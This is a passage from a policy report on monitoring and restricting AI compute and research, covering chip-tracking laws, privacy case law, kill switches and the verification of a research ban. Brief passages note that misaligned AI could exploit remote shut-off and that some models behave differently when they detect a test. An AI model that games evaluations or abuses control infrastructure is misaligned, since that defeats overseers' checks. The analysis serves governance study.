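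Supporters have tried to reassure gamers. When the same committee debated the AI Overwatch Act, a related bill on chip sales to China, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that "this is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions", as Roll Call (2026) reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren described a broader aim shortly before a Senate hearing in December, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but even that would not affect domestic buyers.

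Trade groups and security specialists have opposed the bill. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked the House committee to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review first whether they were technically feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that the bill would create new weaknesses in US chips. The June 2026 text addresses part of this criticism by requiring the Secretary to consult industry, weigh the risk of new vulnerabilities and prioritize confidentiality. It also permits a waiver if the checks place too great a burden on US competitiveness.

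By December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final package, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the text had changed little. As of 4 December Congress had not published or passed the package, so the wording of the data-centre exclusion could still change.

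### NVIDIA's tracking tool

NVIDIA built much of what the bill would require while Congress was still debating it. In late 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The software relied on the security functions of data-centre chips. NVIDIA's tool for data-centre operators is now called Fleet Intelligence.

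A customer installs a program on its servers to read information from the GPUs and send it to NVIDIA's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program is open source and can read data but not change anything. It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre hardware, with attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

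Besides location, the tool collects data on power use, processor activity, memory traffic and the performance of links between machines, Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A workload classifier needs much the same measurements. NVIDIA offers them to help operators find faults and save energy, and it cannot use the tool to switch a GPU off. Jacobs expected the software to do little against smuggling as long as operators could decline to install it.

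NVIDIA has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some cloud companies. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November NVIDIA announced a wider requirement for overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, they must use Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. NVIDIA will also visit sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

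The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. This is evidence that location checks work at a useful scale when operators cooperate, which weakens the industry's earlier objection that the technology was untested. It is not evidence that the checks would stop a determined smuggler. NVIDIA has not announced a start date for the new requirement or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalties.

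NVIDIA can impose the tool on these customers because they depend on the company for their next delivery. Someone who has bought one graphics card from a shop needs only driver updates from NVIDIA after that, and could do without those if they used the card only for training.

### The distance from monitoring homes

Both the 2025 and 2026 texts of the Chip Security Act include some parts of a home-monitoring scheme. They would let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which is the ownership registry described above. But the Congressional Budget Office expects the March version to require only 10 additional staff and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Spread over 100 million gaming cards, that is about two cents per card each year. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5 percent of the cards, each of the 10 officials would have to investigate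 half a million innocent owners.

The bigger gap is that none of these measures gives a government information about what people compute at home. Export controls concern where a chip goes, and the Chip Security Act would add a check on whether it stayed there. The November rule on data centres does concern use, but it relies on companies that know their customers. NVIDIA's limiter responded to activity on home computers without reporting it to anyone.

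Getting that information under US law would require Congress to drop the exclusions for gaming hardware and for chips inside the United States. Congress would then have to restore and extend the work on verifying workloads, which was removed from the bill between 2025 and 2026.

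## What would monitoring do to privacy and civil liberties?

Monitoring could give a government four separate powers over a graphics card: to know who owns it, where it is and what it is computing, and to switch it off. Courts in the United States and the European Union would probably accept an ownership register. They would be much more likely to strike down continuous checks on what people compute at home, which are the checks a government worried about home training needs most.

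### What each power reveals

An ownership register links a name and address to hardware. This reveals little about a person's opinions or habits, but a leaked register would let burglars find homes with expensive computers. If the rules became stricter, a later government could also use the register to find owners and inspect or confiscate their hardware.

Location checks reveal less about a desktop computer than about a phone, because timed replies can place a home graphics card only within hundreds or thousands of kilometres. But each reply also shows that the computer was on, and comes from an internet address that the owner's provider can usually match to a household. Daily checks on a gaming laptop could record when its owner moved house, travelled or stayed with someone else.

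How much monitoring reveals about a GPU's owner depends on what it records. A counter that reports one total a month shows only how heavily somebody uses the card. A classifier that samples activity every few minutes could show when the owner plays games, edits video or runs a chatbot, and therefore when they are awake and at home. Software that could read the card's memory would reveal far more, including what is on the owner's screen, because the card produces that image.

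A remote switch need not collect information, but it gives officials power over a machine that people use to work, study and talk to one another. In a PC with no other graphics processor, disabling the card would also blank the screen. People might hesitate to criticise an agency that could do this to them.

### Search law in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The police normally need a warrant to search a home, and a judge issues one only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime.

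The Supreme Court applied this rule to remote sensing in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under strong lamps, so they pointed a heat camera at his home from the street. The camera showed only that the garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the building. The Court still held, by five votes to four, that the agents had conducted a search. The government normally needs a warrant if it uses a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could once have learned only by going inside. The majority considered all details of a home intimate, so it rejected the argument that the heat revealed nothing intimate.

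A report that a graphics card in someone's bedroom has been training a neural network reveals much more than a thermal scan showing a warm wall. The government could argue that software for measuring graphics cards is already in general public use, but owners choose to install that software and can remove it.

Electricity data is the closest precedent. The city of Naperville, Illinois, used smart meters to record residents' electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that this was a search, since the readings could reveal what people were doing at home. The court also held that the search was reasonable without a warrant because the city was modernising its grid, did not collect the data to prosecute anyone, and had promised not to give it to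 the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made the data easier for the police to obtain.

A scheme to detect illegal training would have trouble meeting those conditions, because its purpose would be to find violations and its classifier would probably need readings more often than every 15 minutes. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected police checkpoints that stopped drivers without suspicion to look for drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. It added that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. A government might therefore defend a short emergency search for a particular training run, but would struggle to justify permanent checks on 100 million cards.

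It would also be hard to get warrants from the results of mass checks. In the earlier example, only one flag in about 53,000 was correct, so a flag alone would fall well short of probable cause. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a purchase of 40 cards or a message from the organiser of a training run.

The law on location is less clear. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, averaging 101 points a day. The Supreme Court held that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search, even though a phone company already held them. It stressed that people carry their phones almost everywhere. A desktop computer stays in one place, so a court might not extend the ruling to occasional checks that the computer is still in the country.

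In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority held that the police had conducted a search because they had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but pointed out that this reasoning would give no protection if the government required carmakers to build a tracker into every car. A law requiring location verification in every graphics card would raise the same problem.

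A register would be the easiest of the four powers to defend. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records held by their bank, and *Carpenter* left that ruling in place. A shop's sales records are similar. The strongest barrier may be political. In 1986 Congress prohibited the federal government from using gun dealers' records to create a national firearms register, even though guns are more obviously dangerous than graphics cards.

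Switching off a card raises questions of property and fair procedure. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the state must normally give people notice and a hearing before it helps a creditor seize their household goods, though it allowed exceptions for emergencies. An automatic shut-off would take effect before any hearing, whether it was triggered by an expired licence or by a classifier that flagged the card's use. For large clusters, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

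### Data protection in the European Union

European courts have ruled more directly on collecting data about everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union invalidated a directive that required telecommunications companies to keep all their customers' traffic and location data for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that member states could not impose general and indiscriminate retention of such data even to fight serious crime. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it rejected a German law even though the law limited retention to four weeks for location data and ten weeks for other traffic data.

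The Court has allowed exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it let governments order general retention when they face a serious, genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time and open to review by a court or an independent body. The Court also treats information about a customer's identity as less sensitive than records of their communications. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case (2024), it accepted general retention of internet addresses even to pursue minor offences, provided the addresses were kept strictly separate from other data so that officials could not build a detailed picture of someone's private life.

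These cases concern communications companies, so a court would have to extend them to graphics cards by analogy. An ownership register resembles identity data and would probably be lawful with good safeguards. Frequent records of location and computation are more like the traffic data that the Court has protected. A government could invoke national security, but it would have to show a real threat and keep renewing its case. The possibility that somebody might eventually train a dangerous model at home would probably not keep meeting that test for decades.

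The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would also apply to much of the system. A card's identification number becomes personal data once somebody can link it to the card's owner. The authority would need a legal basis for collecting the data, could collect no more than necessary, and could not freely reuse it for other purposes. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, which would complicate automatic shut-offs. Another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires a user's consent before anyone reads information from their device. Governments may legislate exceptions, but these must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

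### The dispute over scanning private messages

Legislators have already debated whether to make personal devices check whether their owners are sending images of child sexual abuse. End-to-end encryption prevents messaging companies from reading what their customers send, so some governments and companies have proposed scanning messages on the phone before encryption.

Apple announced such a system in August 2021. An iPhone would have compared photos that its owner was uploading to Apple's cloud storage with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Critics objected that a government could force the company to add political or religious images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

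The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that could have obliged messaging companies to scan messages, including on encrypted services. In November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that limited scanning to specific suspects or groups, required a judge's approval, and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states, was divided for three and a half years. In November 2025 it adopted a position that dropped compulsory scanning but would let companies continue to scan voluntarily, and it asked the Commission to review later whether compulsory scanning was needed. The Parliament and the Council then had to negotiate a final law. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator require companies to use approved scanning technology, but ministers told the UK Parliament that the regulator would do so only where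 scanning was technically feasible.

Monitoring graphics cards would be less intrusive in one respect, because a record of processor activity reveals much less than the content of messages, but the case for it is weaker in most other respects. Apple could compare photos with a list of known illegal images. No such list exists for training runs, so monitoring would have to rely on a classifier that could be wrong. People also disagree about whether a model trained at home would be dangerous at all, whereas nearly everyone agrees that the images are harmful. If European governments could not agree on compulsory scanning for an existing, widely condemned crime, they would probably find it harder to agree on compulsory monitoring for a hypothetical danger.

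### A remote control is also a point of attack

Security specialists object to remote controls even when they trust the government that would hold them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a data-centre chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access a device. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features and claims by US experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down.

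NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He distinguished kill switches from optional software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner decides whether to use it.

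Reber cited the Clipper chip, a US government design from 1993 that encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the officials' access and keep the encryption. The design therefore put honest users' security at risk and did not reliably stop anyone determined to evade it. Mandatory switches in home graphics cards could fail in the same way.

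NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers. Its Fleet Intelligence software cannot stop a chip, so it carries a smaller security risk than a kill switch. But Reber's comparison with optional phone software no longer fits, because some cloud companies must now use Fleet Intelligence.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that criminals or even misaligned AI systems could use remote shut-off to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering people. They consider remote shut-off justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Time-limited licences add another weakness for home users. An attacker could stop cards around the world, without breaking the cryptography, by keeping the licensing servers offline until the licences expired.

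European human rights law may also limit such designs. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered an order that the messaging service Telegram help the Russian security service decrypt the messages of six users. The Court accepted that this would have required weakening encryption for every user, and held that this was disproportionate. By the same reasoning, a court could reject a law that made 100 million cards less secure to stop a few of them.

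### When could surveillance be justified?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for accepting such intrusions. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Punishing them afterward would not help, so governments would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance.

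Bostrom describes an extreme way to do this, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend building it today, but he argues that if technology ever makes mass destruction that easy, civilisation will very probably be devastated unless it has much stronger policing and global governance. He also acknowledges that the same system could help a despot stay in power.

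Applying this argument to home AI requires evidence that a model somebody could train at home would, like the household bomb, be cheap, hugely destructive and hard to defend against. Nobody has shown this. The argument would also justify monitoring more than training. Anyone with a copy of a dangerous model could use it, so governments would have to watch which models people run and perhaps what they ask the models. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that controls on running models would need more invasive measures, and they conclude that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained.

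It would take years to get monitoring hardware into most gaming cards, so a government that waited for proof of danger might be too late. But acting early would create a surveillance system that a later government could switch on for other reasons, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Where supporters of chip controls draw the line

Nobody in the main debate over compute governance proposes monitoring every home computer. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware partly to protect privacy, since people now conduct most of their economic, political and private lives through computers. They also recommend legal safeguards and regular reviews of which hardware the controls cover. The commentary *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that hardware limits intrude much less on individual rights than controls on software or publishing. Its author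 also prefers a fixed FLOP limit to a licensing agency, because such an agency might favour large, established companies.

Scher and colleagues also reject monitoring consumer computers, but their draft agreement would be highly intrusive for owners of clusters above its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. These owners might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. For training runs that need approval, inspectors could examine all the code and data, including any personal or medical records. The draft requires access logs and forbids inspectors from taking data away.

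Other advocates would set the limit lower. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that it might be illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. The page concedes that this would hinder a few people with interesting projects, but accepts this because a limit that is too high could lead to human extinction. That argument works when the limit affects only a few owners of machines worth over $200,000, but the same reasoning could justify lowering the limit to one gaming card if algorithms improved enough.

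Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their system, and they propose multinational control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Someone who thinks such a superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon has little reason to accept new surveillance to prevent it.

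### Is chip regulation a surveillance state?

These arguments were tested in a 2026 dispute over a detailed proposal called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a year-by-year scenario to 2040 in which the United States makes only good choices about AI. The United States and China agree to register AI chips, inspect data centres and slow the development of AI. Eventually either country could halt the chips in those data centres at any time.

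Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against critics who called it Orwellian. He compares it with US controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most people barely notice. He estimates that the chip industry would go from about average regulation to being among the most regulated 5 percent of industries. He adds that chipmakers already have to verify their customers' identities under rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 with little public protest.

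The comparison with drug regulation supports controls on factories and data centres better than controls on individuals, because regulation becomes more intrusive when the government has to find small quantities in private hands. Alexander notes that pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A similar system for graphics cards would create a register of private buyers. He also notes that the prohibition of cocaine led to street searches and police raids without warning.

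Plan A tries to avoid this by leaving consumer devices alone. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to recruit secretly. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, governments might sell a limited number of tradable production permits or require chips that are unsuitable for training. Neither measure involves watching what people compute. But the estimate depends on how efficient training is. If the compute needed for a given model fell to a third of its previous level each year, the share of devices needed would drop from 5 percent to 0.06 percent in four years. Leaving consumer devices alone therefore depends on Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress as well as its controls on chips.

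*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different privacy problem. It predicts that most business, engineering and politics will soon run through AI in data centres, where Plan A would give governments physical access to the data. Plan A promises that some services will not store users' conversations, but limits those services to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The cap for services without that promise can be as high as 100 billion, a million times as many. A government could also keep the monitoring and drop the promise. Protecting people's home computers would do little for their privacy if they had to send all their important work to a monitored data centre.

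One of Plan A's authors replied that governments and companies would have even more opportunity for surveillance under most alternatives, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about them. He added that the plan could still work with far more private services. In a discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, another author conceded that more government involvement is a downside if one expects governments to handle it badly. The two authors and their critics agree that the powers could be abused, but disagree about whether the plan would make abuse more likely than the alternatives would.

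Supporters and opponents of halting AI disagree more broadly about whether a halt would eventually require serious violations of liberty. Some supporters think governments could stop research into better algorithms and faster chips long before home computers became dangerous. They also suggest that expensive AI chips could run only software signed by an approved body, as iPhones and games consoles do. Opponents answer that people who dislike such restrictions on a phone or console can buy an ordinary PC, but a law covering all powerful hardware would remove that choice. The supporters' case is plausible while the chips are rare and progress is gradual. It would fail if a sudden discovery made existing home computers sufficient for dangerous AI, because governments could not put restrictions into hardware that people already owned.

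### Can verification preserve privacy?

Many researchers hope that cryptography and secure chips can confirm that people are obeying a rule without revealing anything else. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* presents this as an alternative to intrusive surveillance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute or which training techniques a developer used, without disclosing the model. The table covers how far such methods could protect someone with a graphics card at home.

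| Power | What a good design could hide | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the owner | The buyer's name, if shops accepted an anonymous proof that the buyer was within a legal limit | Resale, theft, and groups of people who each buy a few cards |
| Knowing the location | The measured distance, if the authority learned only whether the card was in a permitted region | The internet address and time of each reply |
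| Knowing the computation | Files, images and models, if the card reported only a total or a yes-or-no answer | Mistakes, tampering, and training shared between many cards |
| Switching the card off | The owner's identity | Loss of the computer, and the risk of abuse or attack |

An anonymous proof of this kind could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of users proving their age to an AI service without revealing their identity. Such proofs suit simple facts but are much less practical for AI workloads, because proving which model produced an answer slows the calculation by several orders of magnitude.

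Hiding the source of location replies is harder. A relay server could conceal the owner's internet address, but the detour would add delay, which would make the distance estimate even less useful.

Gloria Z examines trusted execution environments (TEEs) for computation. A TEE is a protected part of a processor that hides its data from the rest of the machine and attests which program it is running. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services around TEEs so the companies cannot read their users' requests. An authority could require an approved program in the TEE to record how much compute it uses while keeping the requests secret.

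Trusted execution environments (TEEs) work best when the authority controls access to the building where the hardware is kept. At home, the owner can attack the chip directly, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs. The public would also have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could forge reports. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is difficult to audit.

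She also points out that an attestation covers only one program, so the same machine could run another, unreported program alongside it. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, secretly using 1 percent of the capacity would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. An authority could detect this by counting all the work on each chip, but detailed counters create a new privacy risk, because attackers have used them to work out secret data inside a TEE.

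These difficulties explain why most proposals concentrate on data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify data-centre rules within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special hardware and a facility that both sides trust for confidential checks. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would keep confidential data inside the monitored building and disclose only what the parties had agreed on beforehand. Private individuals would have to take such an arrangement on trust because, unlike companies, they could not hire staff to negotiate and audit it.

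Cryptography can also prevent one official from controlling a remote switch. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips with published designs that accept only rules approved by several parties. Sastry and colleagues compare shared control to nuclear weapons that need more than one person to unlock, but note that each party with a veto would gain enormous power. Requiring a judge's approval for every shut-off would protect home users better, but would remove the speed that makes automatic enforcement attractive.

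A fixed limit in the hardware would be better for privacy because it would not report anything. NVIDIA has already sold gaming cards with reduced AI speed, and Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that communicate quickly only with a small, approved group of other chips. But low-communication training can run over ordinary internet connections, so a limit on fast connections would not stop it.

Private reporting can also fail to detect decentralised training. If 10,000 owners shared a run of 10^24 FLOP, each could truthfully prove that their card had done no more work than a gamer's, and the run would still take place. To find it, an authority would have to learn which cards were exchanging updates, which means collecting records of who communicates with whom. This is the kind of data that the EU's Court of Justice has most consistently protected from general retention.

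## How would restrictions on training algorithms work?

A government that does not want to inspect home computers could try to stop the research that would make them dangerous. Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement defines the research that countries would have to restrict, and Article IX sets out how they would check on one another. These rules would directly affect far fewer people than requiring a licence for every graphics card. However, inspectors would be looking for ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips.

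### What Article VIII restricts

The article covers four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capability towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it;
- distributed or decentralised training methods that would let somebody develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the limits on FLOP;
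- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Scher and colleagues include chips partly because a more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which would make a data centre easier to hide. They also want the article to cover approaches other than machine learning. If one of these, such as copying the wiring of the brain, seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, countries could restrict it too.

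A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would have a Research Controls division that sorted restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and open it to the division for review. They could not carry out, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish "prohibited" research, and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from carrying it out. The list of banned activities is long because a company in one country might hire somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would then have to stop its part of the work.

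If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from an Executive Council on which the United States and China would each have a veto. A research project that was legal when it began could therefore become a crime a week later.

Research on specific applications would remain legal as long as it did not advance general cognitive ability. The draft lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, and encourages countries to pursue them.

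### The earlier draft and consumer hardware

An earlier version of the agreement, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was considerably broader. The table compares Articles VIII and IX of the two versions.

| Subject | Earlier online draft | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General training methods | Any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier models | Only significant gains towards superintelligence or dramatic savings of compute |
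| Decentralised training | All such methods | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities |
| Consumer hardware | Training methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware | Not named in the article |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| Specific applications | No exemption in the article | Permitted and encouraged |
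| Tracking of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

The earlier text would clearly have restricted a method for training a larger model in the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090. Under the later text, the division would have to decide whether the method helped people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. It probably would not if it only worked on a single card, but it might if it also made it easier to link thousands of cards. DiLoCo and the techniques behind Pluralis-8B could fall under either version because they are designed to train models across many separate machines.

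The later draft still mentions consumer hardware. In their notes, Scher and colleagues give research into consumer devices that train AI efficiently as an example of work that countries might need to restrict later. Such a restriction could affect companies that design gaming cards as well as the programmers who use them.

### The list of approved techniques

The draft also controls which methods developers may use. The technical body would maintain an AI Technique Whitelist, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on it. A developer would proceed as follows:

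1. It submits all its code, all its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before training begins.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the facility, check that the code uses only approved methods.
3. Both countries' inspectors approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or ask for changes.
4. During training, the developer may make small changes of kinds that the technical body has approved in advance. It must hand over saved copies of the model on request, and the body can pause the run if the model shows worrying capabilities.

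Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains why this could hinder even a secret project. A covert group might discover a better method on a small hidden cluster, but it would want many more chips to train a large model, and most of the world's chips would be in monitored facilities. If the group used its method there, the inspectors would find that it was not on the list. They could stop the run and would have evidence of prohibited research.

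The list would protect much less against decentralised training at home, because participants would not submit anything to anyone. It also would not apply below 10^22 FLOP, although prohibited research would still be illegal at that scale.

Inspectors would also test the models that developers trained under supervision. If a model performed much better than expected from its compute and approved methods, somebody might have improved the methods in secret. But Scher points out that researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and that some models behave differently when they detect a test. An unexpectedly high score could justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

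### How inspectors would check on researchers

Under Article IX, an agency in every country would keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explain the rules to them and punish violations. It would also run a secure channel for people who accidentally discovered something prohibited.

Countries could check one another's compliance. The United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, and the researcher's own country could supervise the interview. They could also monitor where such people worked. If a dozen experts left their jobs and nobody could identify their new employer, that would be a reason to investigate. Auditors could work full-time inside organisations such as former AI developers, as inspectors have done at US nuclear power plants since 1978.

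The draft agreement would support experts as well as supervise them. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, as a model for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the agreement.

A separate article would protect whistleblowers by cancelling any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and by offering asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests paying them too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A good tip could lead to a "challenge inspection", in which a country has to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so its first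 members, the United States and China, could each block inspections of their own laboratories.

Scher lists 28 measures. Eight are meant to find or deter secret projects, 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of monitored chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models or methods from appearing or spreading. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most useful against secret projects. For declared organisations he prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that reads a company's code and tells inspectors only whether it contains prohibited work. That would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to know that the check ran every time and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Other measures would be harder to defend, such as lie detectors, which scientists have not established are reliable for screening, and sting operations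 against researchers willing to join an illegal project.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk introducing the draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the methods as "to some extent a kitchen sink approach". His 2026 catalogue lists more options, but he still does not know how easily countries could verify a ban.

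A legal ban might deter more research than inspections would, because most researchers want a legal job and investors avoid criminal enterprises. Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

If progress slowed in proportion to a drop in research to 10 percent, the draft's hardware limit would take 39 years to shrink to a single RTX 5090, instead of 3.9. This assumes that algorithms now improve threefold a year and would improve at a tenth of that rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since many researchers now duplicate one another's work and losing some of them would have little effect. A single breakthrough could also cancel several years of the delay.

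### How many researchers would governments have to watch?

Interviews and employment checks are practical only if the group is small. Scher and colleagues give several estimates of its size, depending on who counts as a researcher. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation of how many interviewers would be needed if each person had four interviews a year and each interviewer could conduct 400.

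| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend the leading AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 100,000 for every 10 million people |

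Scher and colleagues reached the estimate of 5,000 by adding up the named contributors to six AI models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. They nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies that do not publish such lists. In an earlier talk, Scher put the number at only 1,000 to 2,000. In 2026 he thought tens of thousands was a reasonable overall figure for the people relevant to frontier development.

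An agency could manage any of these groups up to the size of the conference attendees, but the millions of people with basic skills would be far too many to manage. A government would have to hope that hardly any of them could make an important discovery.

That hope is more reasonable for frontier models than for training at home. The estimate of a few hundred critical people rests partly on a remark by David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Experience with huge clusters is less relevant to training a model well on 40 gaming cards. The people who trained INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B worked for start-ups outside the leading AI companies, so a watch list based on those companies would have missed most of them.

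In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) describes two further ways to escape the checks. Researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. A government could also run a secret programme and keep inspectors out on grounds of military secrecy. Even if a government had no such programme, its rivals could not be sure it didn't. Barnett sees one advantage for inspectors, since a government would find it hard to recruit many of the best-known researchers without anybody noticing their absence.

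### Published methods and new ideas

A ban could not retract research that is already public, such as the papers on DiLoCo and on the compression used for Covenant-72B, which many people have copies of. Read literally, the draft's ban on sharing prohibited research could make it illegal to teach these methods, but it would not stop people who already knew them from using them. Restrictions could at best hold decentralised training near the level it had reached when they began. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on efficient distributed training, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

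Companies could keep their unpublished methods secret. Scher expects this to limit covert groups to what the open research community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. But such secrets are often small enough for an employee to remember, so he expects secrecy only to delay covert groups.

Preventing new discoveries would also be difficult if they needed little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much past discoveries needed. Barnett identified 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then estimated how many of the innovations would have been possible if a regulator had capped either total FLOP or hardware speed.

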